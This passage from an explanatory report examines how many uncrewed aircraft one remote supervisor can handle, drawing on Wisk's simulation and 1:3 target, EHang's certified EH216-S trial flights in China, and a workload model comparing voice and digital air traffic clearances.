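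The most useful missing figure is how much longer controllers waited for an answer with three aircraft than with one. If the wait hardly changed, even when two aircraft had problems at the same time, that would be good evidence for the ratio. A small number of successful runs would not be good evidence, because even 60 flights without a serious mistake would be statistically compatible with a mistake on one flight in 20.

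The route also limits what the simulation can show. The two airports are only about 55 kilometres apart, roughly a quarter of an hour at 200 kilometres per hour, so the simulation did not test shift changes or supervisor fatigue late in a long ocean crossing. The aircraft also flew in one region, with similar weather and airspace. But the controllers used their ordinary procedures, which makes the exercise more relevant than the drone workload studies to flying among airliners.

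Wisk planned to have one "multivehicle supervisor" for three aircraft by 2030, according to Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Unveils Proposed Concept Of Operations*. The company considers this 1:3 ratio essential to an affordable service, according to AIN (2026). As an illustration, if a supervisor costs $90 an hour and each aircraft carries six paying passengers an hour, supervision costs $15 per passenger at 1:1, $5 at 1:3 and $1.50 at 1:10. As with delivery drones, most of the saving comes from the first few extra aircraft, so an air taxi company has much less to gain from going far beyond 1:3.

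### EHang's passenger flights in China

The Chinese manufacturer EHang has gone further with passengers than Wisk by starting with a much easier kind of flight. Its EH216-S is a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically and has no pilot on board. China's aviation authority has certified the aircraft's design, production and airworthiness, and in 2025 it issued operating certificates to an EHang company in Guangzhou and to Hey Airlines, a joint venture in Hefei.

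The certificates allow paid passenger services in approved areas, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Government. In Hefei, according to businessaviation.aero's *EHang receives air operator certificates for its EH216-S*, the aircraft may make sightseeing flights at Luogang Park by day and in normal weather, along approved routes over sparsely populated areas. They must stay outside controlled airspace, which keeps them away from airliners and removes most of the radio work that Wisk's supervisors had to do.

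Regular commercial service had not begun by late summer 2026. In mid-July, a reporter for China's National Business Daily found that the Hefei site was still in trial operation and had no approval to sell tickets to the public (吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, said that approval in Hefei had been delayed because regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in June involving a crewed light aircraft. The company withdrew its 600-million-yuan revenue forecast for the year and did not replace it.

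EHang's publicity is inconsistent about this. *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (EHang, 2026), published on 10 August, described the aircraft as "now commercially operated". Fifteen days later, EHang (2026) reported 17 months of "routine trial operations" at its two Chinese sites. The second description fits the newspaper's reporting much better. Evidently, a company with a certificate that permits paid flights still needs further approval before it can sell tickets.

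An EHang executive put the number of pilotless passenger flights in Hefei at more than 5,000, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). If they all took place within the trial period, they averaged about ten a day. Even with no accidents, 5,000 flights are compatible with a true accident rate as high as about one in 1,700. EHang also claims nearly 100,000 safe flights for the whole EH216 series, which would lower that limit to about one in 33,000. Both totals come from the company and are far too small to test an airliner's safety target.

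EHang describes the work on the ground only in general terms, as operational support, airspace coordination and emergency response. It does not give the ratio of staff to aircraft or the number of interventions. At ten flights a day, a full-time supervisor in Hefei would have little to do in any case. EHang's first point-to-point test route, in Guangzhou, may provide more informative evidence, because the company is testing the dispatch of several aircraft and its responses to contingencies there.

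### Why one person gets three aircraft instead of 30

A delivery drone usually requires no action from its supervisor, but the supervisor of an aircraft under air traffic control must respond to every instruction. In Adams's comparison of three uses of drones, communication affected workload more than the number of aircraft did, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Suppose each aircraft receives 20 instructions an hour at random times, and the supervisor takes 15 seconds to hear, read back and carry out each one. Radio work then takes five minutes an hour per aircraft, so the work for 12 aircraft would fill the whole hour. If the instructions are digital and the supervisor takes three seconds to approve what the software proposes, the work falls to one minute an hour per aircraft.

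| Aircraft | Time spent on voice instructions | Calls that arrive during another aircraft's exchange | Time spent approving digital instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | None | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 83% | 54% | 17% |
| 20 | Impossible (167%) | – | 33% |

With three aircraft, the supervisor is on the radio for only a quarter of the time, but about one call in six comes while the supervisor is attending to another aircraft. The controller then has to repeat the call, perhaps while other traffic gets closer. These figures assume that each aircraft is on a different radio frequency. Only one person can speak on a frequency at a time, so calls to aircraft that share one don't overlap. Three air taxis near one airport are therefore easier to supervise than three cargo aircraft in different regions.

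Digital clearances would raise the number of aircraft per supervisor most directly. The controller sends the instruction as data, the software checks it against the route and the fuel, and the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor is busy, the message stays on the screen. If digital messages replaced voice completely, 25% of a supervisor's time would cover 15 aircraft instead of three. Urgent instructions, such as an immediate turn, would probably stay on voice for longer. If a quarter of all instructions stayed on voice, the same 25% would cover seven aircraft.

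Operators of uncrewed aircraft cannot make this change alone. In a paper on command links, ICAO assumes that air traffic services will not change to suit these aircraft, which must carry the same communications as crewed ones. This spares controllers from learning special procedures for each new aircraft, but it also keeps a person on the radio wherever controllers use voice. Wisk hopes that data from its work with NASA will help simplify and eventually digitise this communication. In the meantime, software could transcribe the controller's words and draft the reply. This would save some time without changing air traffic control, but a supervisor would still have to catch occasional errors, such as a wrong altitude.

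Digital clearances would help less in emergencies. A delivery company may be able to land its whole fleet with one command, but large aircraft need runways or landing pads, and controllers have to fit each diversion around other traffic. If a storm closes the destination and new clearances are arranged one at a time, at two minutes each, the third aircraft waits four minutes for its turn and the fifteenth waits 28, which may exceed an electric air taxi's battery reserve. To supervise 15 aircraft safely, an operator would also need diversion plans that controllers had accepted in advance and could activate together, or enough colleagues to take over aircraft within minutes.
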